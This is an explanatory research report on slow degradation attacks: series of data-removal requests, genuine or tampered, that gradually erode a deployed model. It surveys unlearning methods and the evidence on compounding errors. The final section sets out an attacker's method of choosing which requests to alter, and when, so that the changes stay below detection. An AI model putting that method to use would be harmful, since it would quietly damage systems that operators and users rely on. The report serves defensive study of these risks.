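# Slow degradation attacks on deployed models through repeated data-removal requests

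## What happens when someone asks for their data to be removed from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is any method of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. People in the European Union, California and elsewhere can demand that a company erase their personal data, but deleting the stored data does not undo the training of a model that has already used them. In a removal request, someone asks the company to take certain data and their influence out of the model. Some ways of fulfilling these requests alter the model each time, so anyone who can file them has a little control over a system that other people depend on. A slow degradation attack abuses that control through a series of requests meant to do large total harm through updates that each look harmless.

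Few experiments directly test slow degradation attacks. Most either remove a single batch of data or process a long series of requests with no attacker. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out that researchers often pick the data to remove uniformly at random, which real requesters would not do. They also consider unlearning methods not yet suitable for large-scale deployment.

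### Erasing the record and erasing its effect

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The right applies in several situations, such as when a person withdraws the consent that justified the processing, and it has exceptions. Section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act similarly requires a business that receives a verifiable request to delete the person's information "from its records" (Greenberg Traurig, *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*).

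It is unclear whether these duties apply to the model itself. In September 2024 California extended its definition of personal information to AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". According to Francis, Do and Gray in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, legislative staff thought a company could comply by filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person out of the training data, fine-tuning the model, or manipulating its parameters directly. The choice makes a large difference to an attacker, because an output filter leaves the parameters unchanged and repeated requests therefore cannot degrade the underlying model, though the company has to keep the data it screens for. Regulators have also disagreed about whether models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store it. According to a summary by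 the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Data Protection Board later took the view that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous.

The technical case for removing data from the model as well as from storage is firmer. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes that attackers can still learn about individuals from a model after its operator has deleted those individuals' records. One way is membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data.

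The operator also can't simply subtract what the record contributed. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each computed from a small random batch of records. Each step starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so a record used in the tenth step affects every later step. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) add in *Machine Unlearning* that nobody has an efficient function for measuring one record's effect on the parameters of a complex model. Even two training runs on identical data can produce different models.

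### Four ways to meet a request

The simplest but crudest way to remove the data is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retained data, which is everything except the data to remove (the forget set). The forget set can be larger than the request suggests. In an example from *ICCU* (2026), unlearning a fictitious author in a test dataset means removing the author's birthplace, parents and works along with the name. Full retraining leaves no doubt about the result, so researchers use the retrained model as the reference for judging methods that need less compute. However, retraining takes about as much compute as the original training, and an operator without access to the training data cannot do it.

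This is often the case in federated learning, where many participants (hospitals, say, or phones) train a shared model but keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to remove one participant's influence. Either the server corrects the shared model and redistributes it, or the participants correct their copies before sending them back.

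Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by training the system so that each record affects only a small part of it. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), divides the dataset into shards and trains one model on each in isolation. Within each shard, the operator adds data one slice at a time and saves the model's parameters before each addition. The system combines the models' predictions by vote. When a removal request arrives, the operator finds the shard that contains the record, returns to the last parameters saved before the record was added, and retrains only that shard's model from there without the record.

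With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA ran 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points (counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the top five). Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced this loss to about 2 points. These tests involved a few dozen requests at most and no attacker. Sharding also stops saving time once the requests outnumber the shards by about three to one, so a long series of requests would eliminate the speedup. Newer variants work on the same principle. *IDSISA* (2026), for instance, uses estimates of each record's influence to decide how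 to divide the data, but still retrains the affected shard.

A one-step correction avoids retraining altogether. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, work it out for linear classifiers. Training ends at the parameters ŵ where the total loss is lowest, so the gradient of the loss (its slope in every direction) is zero there. Take out one record and the gradient of the remaining loss at ŵ is no longer zero. It is −Δ, where Δ is the gradient that the removed record had been contributing, including its share of any penalty on large parameters. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which that gradient changes as the parameters move. One Newton step then leads to the corrected parameters:

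w′ = ŵ + H⁻¹Δ

The term H⁻¹Δ is the record's influence function. For example, suppose the model is a single number w that minimises the sum of squared distances to the records 2, 4 and 9. Training gives ŵ = 5, the mean. Removing the 9 uses Δ = 2(5 − 9) = −8 and, from the two remaining records, H = 4. The step gives w′ = 5 − 8/4 = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4.

The answer is exact because squared loss is quadratic. For logistic regression the step is slightly off, and the leftover gradient can reveal something about the removed record, so Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during training to mask it. Their worst-case bound on the leftover gradient from a single removal shrinks as the dataset grows. Inverting H takes the most computation, on the order of d³ operations for d parameters. For neural networks, researchers substitute approximations that need less computation but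 have less theoretical support. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) describes the assumptions behind provable guarantees, such as a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), as impractical.

For large language models a common choice is gradient ascent on the forget set. Ordinary training lowers a loss that is large when the model gives low probability to the next word of a text. Ascent runs this backwards. The operator feeds in the passages to remove, computes the gradient of the loss on them, and moves the parameters θ a small distance uphill:

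θ ← θ + η∇L(θ; forget set)

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. The operator repeats this until the model no longer reproduces the passages. The formula has no built-in stopping point, since the loss grows without limit as the passages' probability approaches zero. The model uses the same parameters for other text, so too much ascent causes over-unlearning, in which the model loses knowledge the request did not cover. Operators can counter this by training on retained data at the same time. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists several more restrained versions, including ascent confined to selected modules or to small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters.

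Both the Newton step and gradient ascent start from the parameters that the previous update left behind. Retraining goes back to the data.

### What counts as removal

Full retraining and SISA aim at exact unlearning, and the other two methods are forms of approximate unlearning, a cheaper change to the parameters that aims to come close to retraining. The formal definitions need a little notation. Let D be the training data, x the record to remove, and D∖x the data without it. Let A be the training algorithm, so that A(D) is the trained model, and let U be the unlearning algorithm, which takes the model, the data and the record as inputs. Unlearning is exact if, for every dataset and every record in it,

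U(A(D), D, x) has the same probability distribution as A(D∖x).

The definition compares distributions because training is random, and no single pair of models could settle the matter.

Certified unlearning accepts a gap between the two distributions, provided that someone has proved a limit on its size. In the (ε, δ) version that Guo and colleagues give, the following must hold for every dataset, every record and every set S of possible models:

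P(U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ S) + δ

It must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. P(… ∈ S) is the probability that the procedure yields a model in S. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the probabilities. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so no set of models can be more than about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. When both are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

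Requiring only that the unlearned parameters lie close to the retrained ones is too weak, as Guo and colleagues show with a linear model in which one weight is nonzero only if a particular record was in the training data. An algorithm that shrinks this weight almost to zero produces nearly the retrained model, but anyone who sees that the weight is not exactly zero knows that the record was there.

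Researchers disagree somewhat about how completely a record's influence must be removed. A differentially private training algorithm limits the effect of any single record, and Guo and colleagues observe that it satisfies their definition of removal without an unlearning step, though usually with a significant loss of accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues do not count this as forgetting, because the erased record still makes a small contribution to the model.

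Accuracy appears in neither definition. Both compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, so if an attacker takes away data that the model needed, a perfect method delivers the worse model that retraining would have produced. (Whether the ε and δ proved for one request still hold after a thousand is a separate problem.)

### The parts of a slow degradation attack

Requests to a deployed model arrive one after another, and unlearning becomes continual: the operator applies it again and again to the same model, request by request or in periodic rounds. Cianfarani and Cohen treat this as an exchange between a requester and an unlearning algorithm. The exchange starts with a trained model θ₀. In round t the requester names a record, the operator removes it, and the result is a new model θₜ. The requester may make at most k deletions, and the measure of success is

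g(θₖ) − g(θ₀)

where g is whatever the attacker wants to increase; in their study it is the model's expected error.

Under that formula, a single devastating deletion would count as a success. A slow attack must also keep each change g(θₜ) − g(θₜ₋₁) too small to alarm the operator. If the operator investigates only updates that lower accuracy by at least half a percentage point, a hundred updates that each lower it by 0.2 points would go uninvestigated and reduce accuracy by 20 points in total.

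These attacks can differ in who submits the requests. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish people who supply training data, people who file removal requests and people who only query the model, and they note that an attacker who combines these roles is generally stronger. Several people can also act together. Cianfarani and Cohen contrast participants in a medical study, who do not know one another and decide alone, with a guild of romance novelists who vote to withdraw all their books at once. The guild is a collective requester, a group whose members choose their requests together and know one another's data. Its motives may be innocent, but an operator would have trouble telling it from a hostile group that coordinates in the same way.

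Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can see the parameters and, in the fullest version of this setting, also knows the training data and the unlearning algorithm. A black-box attacker can see only the model's answers. Liu and colleagues call attackers with partial knowledge grey-box.

A removal request may contain genuine data, meaning real training records that the requester is entitled to withdraw. Or it may be a crafted request, with data that the attacker has altered, invented or planted so that unlearning it does harm. An operator can catch some invented data by checking whether the submitted records were in the training set, but planted records would pass because they were in it.

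An adaptive requester, who looks at the updated model before choosing the next request, has an advantage over one who must fix the whole list in advance. Adaptive requests can be honest. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, Alice at first leaves her data in a language model, then finds some weeks and several updates later that it has begun to reproduce her personal information, and asks for removal. An attacker can use the same feedback to find out which deletions damage the model most. Formal work often excludes adaptive requests by assumption. For example, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) covers long series of requests but assumes that they are independent of the models the operator has released.

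An attacker may want to reduce the model's overall utility, meaning how well it does its intended work. Or the attacker may want to introduce a particular bias, such as more errors for one group of people or the misidentification of one face, while barely changing overall accuracy.

Data poisoning can also have either aim, but it acts during training, when the model learns from malicious records that the attacker has added to the training set. A slow degradation attack removes data from a model that has already been trained, and it may involve only true records and lawful requests.

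Attackers can combine data poisoning with removal requests. Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which someone plants harmful records together with others that cancel their effect, waits for the operator to train the model, and then requests the removal of the cancelling records so that the harmful ones take effect. Their survey also covers a "slow-down attack", which differs from slow degradation because it uses poisoned data to force the operator into full retraining more often and so use up computing time.

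Some attacks on unlearning work quickly. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites work in which adversaries broadly degraded a language model by tying common, harmless words to what it was to unlearn. If a single update does that much harm, the next accuracy test will probably show it, and the operator can check the most recent request first and restore the version saved just before it. After a slow decline, there is no obviously healthy version to restore, because each saved model is only a little worse than the one before. The harmful requests may also be mixed in with hundreds of other granted requests, many of them from people who only wanted their data removed.

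## Why can many small removals do harm that a single one does not?

Repeated removal requests can degrade a model even when every requester is honest. Approximate unlearning leaves a small error in the model, the next update starts from that model, and many methods never correct the error. The experiments that support this claim involved no attacker. Researchers drew up a series of requests, usually a few dozen at most, applied an unlearning method to each in turn, and measured the effect on the model.

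### How errors build up

A simple formula shows the possibilities. Let eₜ be the gap, after request t, between the unlearned model and the reference model that retraining would have produced. Suppose that each request adds a new error b and that each update multiplies the old error by a factor a:

eₜ = a·eₜ₋₁ + b

If each request multiplies the existing error by a and then adds new error b, with b = 1 and a = 1, the total error reaches 20 after 20 requests. If a = 0.5, so that each update halves the existing error, the total never reaches 2. If a = 1.1, the total is about 57 after 20 requests and grows faster with each one. Real models are far more complicated, but it helps to ask why b isn't zero and whether a is above or below one.

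*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) gives one reason why even a single removal does some harm. It proves that methods combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained data must degrade the model when the forget set is random. A random sample of the training data has the same statistical make-up as new data of that kind, so making the model worse on the sample also makes it worse on the data it will process in use.

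Another reason is that some methods lack information about the retained data. These forget-only methods use just the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model and yet require very different models after the same removal. For example, a model that stores only the median of its data would store 5 for both 1, 5, 9 and 4, 5, 9. After the 9 is removed, the correct median is 3 for the first dataset and 4.5 for the second, but a method given only the 5 and the 9 cannot determine which is correct.

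Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) measured how much repeated removals change a model in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object with over 98 per cent accuracy, and removed 12 styles or 12 objects one at a time. After the first request, the model still drew everything else well. Within a few requests it began losing unrelated styles and objects, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful images. The removed concepts mostly stayed removed, so an operator who checked only whether each removal had worked would have found little wrong.

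The amount of material removed doesn't explain the collapse. When Lee and colleagues went back to the original parameters and removed all the requested concepts together, the model kept much more of its ability. Its distance from the original parameters also stayed nearly constant as the list grew, while sequential removal drove that distance up sharply. They relate distance to harm with an approximate bound. If L is the loss on the concepts to keep, d the distance moved, ∇L the slope of the loss at the original parameters and H its curvature there, then

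change in L ≤ ‖∇L‖·d + ½‖H‖·d²

Near the end of training, the slope is close to zero, so the d² term matters most. Ten equal updates in the same direction make d ten times as large and d² a hundred times as large, while ten at right angles to one another make d only about 3.2 times as large and d² ten times. The bound gives the maximum harm, not the expected harm, and holds only near the original parameters. Lee and colleagues found very little curvature there, which is consistent with the first removal appearing harmless. The later collapse suggests that the model had by then left the region where the approximation works.

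Similar requests tend to push a model's parameters in the same direction, so their effects can compound. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this for a linear model with squared loss in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*. Each ascent update multiplies the current parameters by a matrix and adds a constant. If the forget sets keep activating the same features, each matrix stretches the parameters along the directions those features share by a factor of at least 1 + ρ. After n requests, the stretch is at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ. Shi and colleagues expect ρ to be small in practice, but with an illustrative value of ρ = 0.02, chosen for this report, this lower bound is about 1.5 after 20 requests and 7.2 after 100. Training on retained data at the same time can cancel the stretch if those data pull the parameters hard enough along the same directions.

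Shi and colleagues argue that a model can avoid this growth only if later updates stop working along the shared directions or partly reverse earlier ones. In their experiments on image classifiers, new removals became less effective, and information the model had already unlearned came back without further training on that data. They call this plasticity collapse and define it for models whose overall usefulness stays stable, so an accuracy test would not show it. The growth is a theorem about linear models, but the argument that it leads to these two failures is looser and relies on the experiments.

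Repair can bring the factor a below one. The method in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* takes a fixed number of noisy training steps on the retained data after every request. If the loss curves upwards by at least a minimum amount in every direction, each step shrinks old errors by a constant fraction, and the drop in performance levels off however many requests arrive. Neural network losses don't have that shape, and the paper's tests use logistic regression on handwritten characters.

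Some evidence suggests that repair also works in larger models, at least for a while. In *Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues made a face-recognition model unlearn 80 of 100 people in four rounds of 20. Their method trains on a small store of retained images. Accuracy on the remaining people was 74.4, 74.2, 75.3 and 75.9 per cent after the four rounds. In the last three, this was slightly higher than the original model's accuracy on the same people. An older method, SCRUB, lost about 11 points in the first round but did not get worse after that. The rounds are hard to compare exactly because the test covered fewer people each time.

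The choice of unlearning method can matter more than the number of requests. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025) reports ten rounds of 400 removals from a classifier of handwritten digits. One method ended at 99.1 per cent test accuracy, level with retraining, and another at 29.5 per cent.

### Sequential and independent removal compared

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison for language models and proposes a remedy called ALKN. The researchers made a model unlearn five groups of four authors from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The baseline combined training on retained data with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the model forgets.

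In the continual condition, the model unlearned the groups one after another, while in the independent condition it unlearned each group starting from the original parameters. More forgetting usually does more damage, so Wuerkaixi and colleagues tuned the learning rates until the model forgot about equally in both conditions, measured by the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Continual unlearning still reduced utility more per group, and the difference grew as the series went on. In a further test, unlearning all the groups so far at once caused only a mild decline.

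Their main results, for the small language model Phi-1.5, show how large the losses in utility became. Utility is a combined score for the model's answers on material it should have kept. The percentages are relative to the score just before each group.

| Groups unlearned | NPO with retained data | Lost at this step | ALKN | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.524 | – | 0.524 | – |
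| 1 | 0.482 | 7.9% | 0.513 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.447 | 7.3% | 0.485 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.381 | 14.7% | 0.463 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.309 | 19.1% | 0.458 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.184 | 40.4% | 0.453 | 1.0% |

If removing each group had lowered the baseline's score by the same 7.9 per cent as the first, the score would have ended near 0.35. It ended at 0.18, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after each group to prevent a collapse. Some of the final drop may come from the measurements. The model forgot the fifth group more thoroughly than the others, and the combined score is a harmonic mean, which falls steeply when any one component is low.

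Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish two causes. Accumulative decline is the sum of the damage from each removal. Cascading degradation is an interaction between removals. They found that earlier removals had substantially reduced the probability the model gave to a later group's answers, even before that group was unlearned. The operator then applies the full unlearning procedure to data the model has already partly forgotten, which causes over-unlearning.

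Gradient ascent makes this worse. In logistic regression, each example's effect on the update is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An example at π = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, but if an earlier removal has lowered π to 0.5, the weight is five times as large. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove for a logistic model that unlearning one dataset increases the change caused by unlearning a second, similar one, and that the increase grows with the number of steps.

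ALKN builds on task vectors. Instead of running ascent, the operator trains a copy of the model to know the forget set better, takes the difference between the copy and the current model, and subtracts 0.8 times that difference from the current model. ALKN adds three changes to the training of the copy:

- It weights each word by how well the current model still knows it. With their settings, a word the model predicts with certainty has weight 0.5, and one it predicts with probability 0.5 has weight of about 0.007, so half-forgotten text has almost no effect.
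- It narrows the update from all the parameters to 30 per cent of them during training, favouring those where the forget set and the retained data agree on the direction and avoiding those that earlier removals used.
- It uses a lower learning rate for parameters that earlier removals have already changed a lot.

Without the word weights, ALKN's final score was 0.335 instead of 0.453, and the model also forgot more than necessary. This is the best evidence in the study that cascading degradation contributes to the loss. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report a total reduction of under 0.06 for ALKN, which fits the drop from the first group to the fifth, but the drop from the original model is 0.07.

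The remedy was less successful on harder material. When a larger model, Llama-2-7B, unlearned the text of three Harry Potter books in turn, it scored zero on both measures of utility with the NPO baseline. With ALKN, it kept 66 per cent of its original score on related knowledge and 73 per cent on general text. Each of these series of removals was short, and each removal covered a batch of data, so the percentages don't show how much harm one person's request would do.

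### How quickly small losses compound

In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 3 per cent loss at each step, which could take away up to 45 per cent of a model's utility after 20 steps. These losses compound like interest. If each request removes a fraction r of the remaining utility, then (1 − r)ⁿ of the original utility is left after n requests. For example, a 1 per cent loss per request leaves 82 per cent after 20 requests and half after 69, while a 3 per cent loss leaves 54 per cent after 20 and half after 23.

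Ren and colleagues add that the loss per step is often much greater than 3 per cent, especially when a method changes the parameters directly. The loss per step can also grow. In the ALKN experiments, the baseline's rose about fivefold over five groups, so an operator who extrapolated from the first update would have greatly underestimated the later losses. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *FIT to Forget* and found a sharp decline after only 25 requests under plain gradient ascent.

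Gentler methods do less damage, and the damage is easier to miss. *Rotation Control Unlearning* (2025) includes results for O3, a method that leaves the main parameters alone and stores its changes in small add-on modules. Over three requests to unlearn science subjects, accuracy on retained questions went from 92.2 to 91.1 to 90.3 per cent. Part of that fall reflects a changing test, because the untouched model's score also slipped, but the gap between the two models grew from 0.5 points after the first request to 1.1 after the second and 1.6 after the third. O3's scores on two general question-answering tests did not change between requests, so an operator who relied on those tests would have missed the decline.

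Repeated removals do not always degrade a model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that errors too small to matter in one round could accumulate over several. But through five rounds on the TOFU benchmark, the paper's own method stayed close to retraining on its measure of forgetting and performed decently on retained data.

Attacks are hard to detect because honest removal requests can cause the same gradual decline in utility. If utility has fallen by a fifth after 20 requests, the cause could be a hostile requester, an unlearning method that loses 1 per cent each time, or several honest people who happened to request the removal of similar data. The attacker only has to make the model decline somewhat faster than it would have anyway.

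### Whether order and spacing matter

Exact unlearning makes the order of requests irrelevant to the final model, since retraining on the same remaining data gives the same distribution of models whichever record left first. Approximate unlearning has no such property in general. Take the one-number model from the previous section, trained on 2, 4 and 9 to give 5, and let each ascent step move it away from the unwanted record by a tenth of the distance between them. Removing the 9 and then the 4 takes it to 4.6 and then 4.66. Removing the 4 and then the 9 takes it to 5.1 and then 4.71. Retraining on the remaining record gives 2. (The Newton step also gives 2 in either order.)

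Yu, He and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a related kind of path dependence in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They prove that, for linear models with more parameters than data points, the order in which a model learned its data affects what happens when it unlearns some of that data. Two models that learned the same datasets in opposite orders start unlearning with slightly different parameters, and gradient ascent amplifies the difference exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can stay close to the retrained model.

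Yu and colleagues then trained five Llama and Qwen language models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics and refusals to answer unsafe questions. Each model had four versions, which differed only in when the refusals came during training. They made every version unlearn the refusals in the same way. The effect on accuracy in a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions of the same model. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the refusals had come last, which they call a recency effect. Some versions made almost identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps, so testing a model beforehand may not reveal how it will respond to a removal.

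These experiments vary the order of training and do not test the order of requests. But each unlearning update also changes the parameters from which the next one starts, so request order probably affects these methods too. The impossibility result covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. It does not rule out order-independence for methods that use retained data or prepare for removal during training. *ICCU* avoids the problem by leaving the parameters unchanged. It turns each request into written refusal rules and adds them to a common store, whose final contents are the same whatever order the requests arrive in.

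A model's parameters do not change while it waits, so the spacing of requests matters because of what the operator does between them. For example, the operator may process unrelated requests. Wuerkaixi and colleagues carried out seven removals, alternating between news articles and Harry Potter books. Moving from news to a book did little damage, but the baselines lost a lot of utility when the next batch of news arrived. This suggests that similar requests can interact even when an unrelated removal separates them, which matters for an attacker who chooses when to file them.

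The operator may collect requests and process them together. Five requests made in one week might then lead to a single update, rather than the five updates they would cause if spread over five months. Lee and colleagues and Wuerkaixi and colleagues both found that joint removal compares favourably, but in Lee and colleagues' version the operator returns to the original parameters and removes everything requested so far. This avoids the accumulated drift, but the operator must repeat all the earlier removals each time a new request arrives.

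## How would an attacker choose which requests to tamper with, and when?

The most direct study of timing is *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (2023), by Zhao, Qian and colleagues. Its attacker files no requests but intercepts other people's, deciding as each one arrives whether to alter it before the operator acts on it. Altering every request would have the largest effect but be conspicuous, so the attacker looks for the few that matter most. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on series of 300 requests, and theirs is one of the few experiments to combine an attacker with a long series.

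### What the attacker can alter

The operator in this study accepts requests to add, delete or modify a record. The attacker owns no training data and can't change the original training set or the test data. In the main version, the attacker has white-box access. They must decide whether to tamper with each request when it arrives, because they can't change it after the operator has processed it.

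If the request is an addition or a modification, the attacker slightly changes the new data. If it is a deletion, the attacker turns it into a request to replace the record with a slightly different one, so the record stays in the training set almost intact.

A tiny alteration of this kind can have a disproportionate effect. Suppose a model is the average of 1,000 values, currently 5, and someone asks to remove a 9. Deleting it lowers the average by about 0.004. If the attacker turns the request into a change from 9 to 9.1, the average rises by 0.0001 instead. Nearly all of the difference comes from blocking the deletion, so an attacker could steer a model just by choosing which deletions go through.

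The same is true of first-order unlearning, the method in the sequential experiments, which makes one gradient step:

θ ← θ − τ(∇ℓ(z̃) − ∇ℓ(z))

Here z is the old record, z̃ its replacement, ℓ the loss and τ the step size. A true deletion has no replacement, so the gradient for z̃ drops out and the model moves by the full effect of z. When z̃ is almost the same as z, the gradients nearly cancel and the model hardly moves.

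The attacker gains more from altering removal requests for records that a logistic regression classifies with low confidence, because records it classifies correctly and with high confidence have little effect on an update.

### Weighing harm against exposure

Zhao and colleagues treat the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe repeated choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next one. It has four parts:

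- The state is the current model together with the incoming request.
- The action is a small alteration to the request, or none.
- The transition is the move to the next state. The operator's update fixes the next model, and the next request comes at random from a fixed distribution.
- The cost is the distance between the updated parameters and those of a target model that the attacker wants to reach.

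The attacker then minimises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ·dₜ + Σ kₜ

where dₜ is the distance from the target after step t, and kₜ is 1 if the attacker tampers at that step and 0 if not. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later distances count for less. The second sum charges the attacker for each tampered step and stands in for the risk of getting caught. Since the formula discounts the distances but not the charge, late tampering costs as much as early tampering and gains less.

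The penalty depends on how often the attacker acts, not on how much they change. In reinforcement learning, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) sets separate limits on the number of attacked steps and the size of each change. Zhao and colleagues limit the size of changes by requiring them to be imperceptible.

In this invented example, a few requests can account for most of the shift an attacker causes. The model is again the mean of 1,000 values, and 300 requests arrive, all of them modifications. Without looking suspicious, the attacker can change the value by 2.0 in 50 of the requests, but by only 0.1 in the other 250. Changing a value moves the mean by a thousandth of that change.

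| Requests altered | Movement of the mean | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 0.125 | 100% |
| The 50 that allow a change of 2.0 | 0.100 | 80% |
| The 250 that allow a change of 0.1 | 0.025 | 20% |
| 50 chosen at random (on average) | 0.021 | 17% |

Tampering with the right 50 requests, a sixth of the total, gives 80 per cent of the effect of tampering with all of them, and almost five times the effect of tampering with 50 chosen at random. These ratios follow entirely from the made-up sizes of the changes that each request allows. If every request allowed the same change, tampering with a sixth of them would give a sixth of the effect.

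The order of the changes doesn't affect the final mean, so the example has so far shown only which requests to alter. But the attacker's formula adds up the distance after every step, so earlier changes count more times. Suppose the mean stays short of the target throughout, there is no discount, and each tampered step adds a penalty of 0.1. Altering one of the 50 valuable requests cuts the distance by 0.002 at that step and every later one. The total reduction exceeds the penalty only if more than 50 steps remain, counting the current one, so the attacker should stop after the 250th request. The other requests are never worth altering, because altering even the first would reduce the total by only 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03.

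The size of the training set limits how much an attacker can change the model through deletions. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently well-behaved convex loss, deleting m of N records moves the best-fitting parameters by at most 2Lm/(MN), where L is an upper limit on the steepness of the loss and M is its minimum curvature. With ten times as many records, the bound for the same 300 deletions is a tenth as large. The theorem compares fully trained models, so it does not cover errors that an approximate deletion method adds.

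### How a policy network learns when to act

In the toy example, the attacker can work out the best plan by hand. With a real model, they would have to know how each alteration affects every later update, but they don't know which requests are coming. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a policy, a neural network that takes the current model and request as input and outputs a proposed alteration and a probability of using it. The attacker alters the request if the probability is at least 0.5.

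The attacker trains on simulated series of requests using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a form of reinforcement learning. DDPG uses one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the total future penalty for each action. After each simulated step, the training procedure corrects the critic by comparing its estimate with the penalty that followed plus its estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the actor towards choices with a lower estimated penalty. Over many runs, the actor should learn to leave a request alone when altering it would reduce future distance by less than the penalty for acting.

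To simulate requests, the attacker needs to estimate what people usually ask for. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on how much an error in this estimate can weaken the attack. Suppose the estimated and true distributions of requests differ by at most υ in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The policy that is best for the estimate then performs within a constant times υ of the truly best policy, so an accurate estimate gives a nearly optimal attack.

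In the toy example, forecasts matter if the attacker can make at most 50 alterations. An attacker who expects only 25 valuable requests may use the other 25 alterations on poor ones early in the series. That would leave only 25 for the valuable requests, and the attack would move the mean by 0.0525 instead of 0.100.

The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The decision process also assumes that the next request doesn't depend on the current model. But people may react to what a model does, as Alice does in Cianfarani and Cohen's example. An attack that visibly changes the model could therefore change later requests and make the attacker's forecast less accurate.

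The attack closely follows an earlier one on models that learn from a stream of data. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the same kind of state, the same training method and a similar theorem. Their bound on the attacker's loss from a bad forecast is

γCε/(1 − γ)²

where C is the largest possible cost of one step and ε is the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the bound is 9,900·C·ε. But the attacker's total discounted cost can never exceed 100·C, so the guarantee gives no information unless ε is below about 0.01.

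Their experiments are more encouraging for the attacker than the bound. In a simulation with 500 data points, an attacker who planned with DDPG finished with a total cost of 1,267, while one who knew all the future data finished with 1,256. The simulation did not include removal requests, but it suggests that an attacker can do well with only a rough idea of the future data.

### What happened over 300 requests

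Zhao and colleagues ran the sequential attack on 10,000 synthetic records, 23,374 records from the Adult census dataset, and images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. Each series of requests mixed additions, deletions and modifications. They made the target model with the paper's separate attack, which picks a single batch of records to remove. They trained the policy once, on data from before the attack, although the method they describe has the attacker improve the forecast as requests come in. They compared the attack against no tampering and against adding random noise to the requests.

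In the first test, the attacker altered all 300 requests. The model moved steadily closer to the target on all three datasets, while the models with random or no tampering did not. The second test varied the number of altered requests. The more the attacker altered, the closer the model came to the one produced by altering all 300, and Zhao and colleagues report comparable performance with fewer alterations. Random noise made little difference however often the attacker added it. The paper presents these results as curves and does not state what share of the full effect a given number of alterations achieves.

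The experiments give good evidence that planned alterations can steer a small model towards a chosen target, but weaker evidence that the policy has learned good timing. Random tampering differs from the learned attack in both which requests it alters and how it alters them, so comparing the two can't show how much timing contributes. A better test would apply the learned alterations at random times. If that attack did almost as well, timing would matter little. The paper also doesn't plot which steps the policy chose, so it is hard to tell what made a request worth altering.

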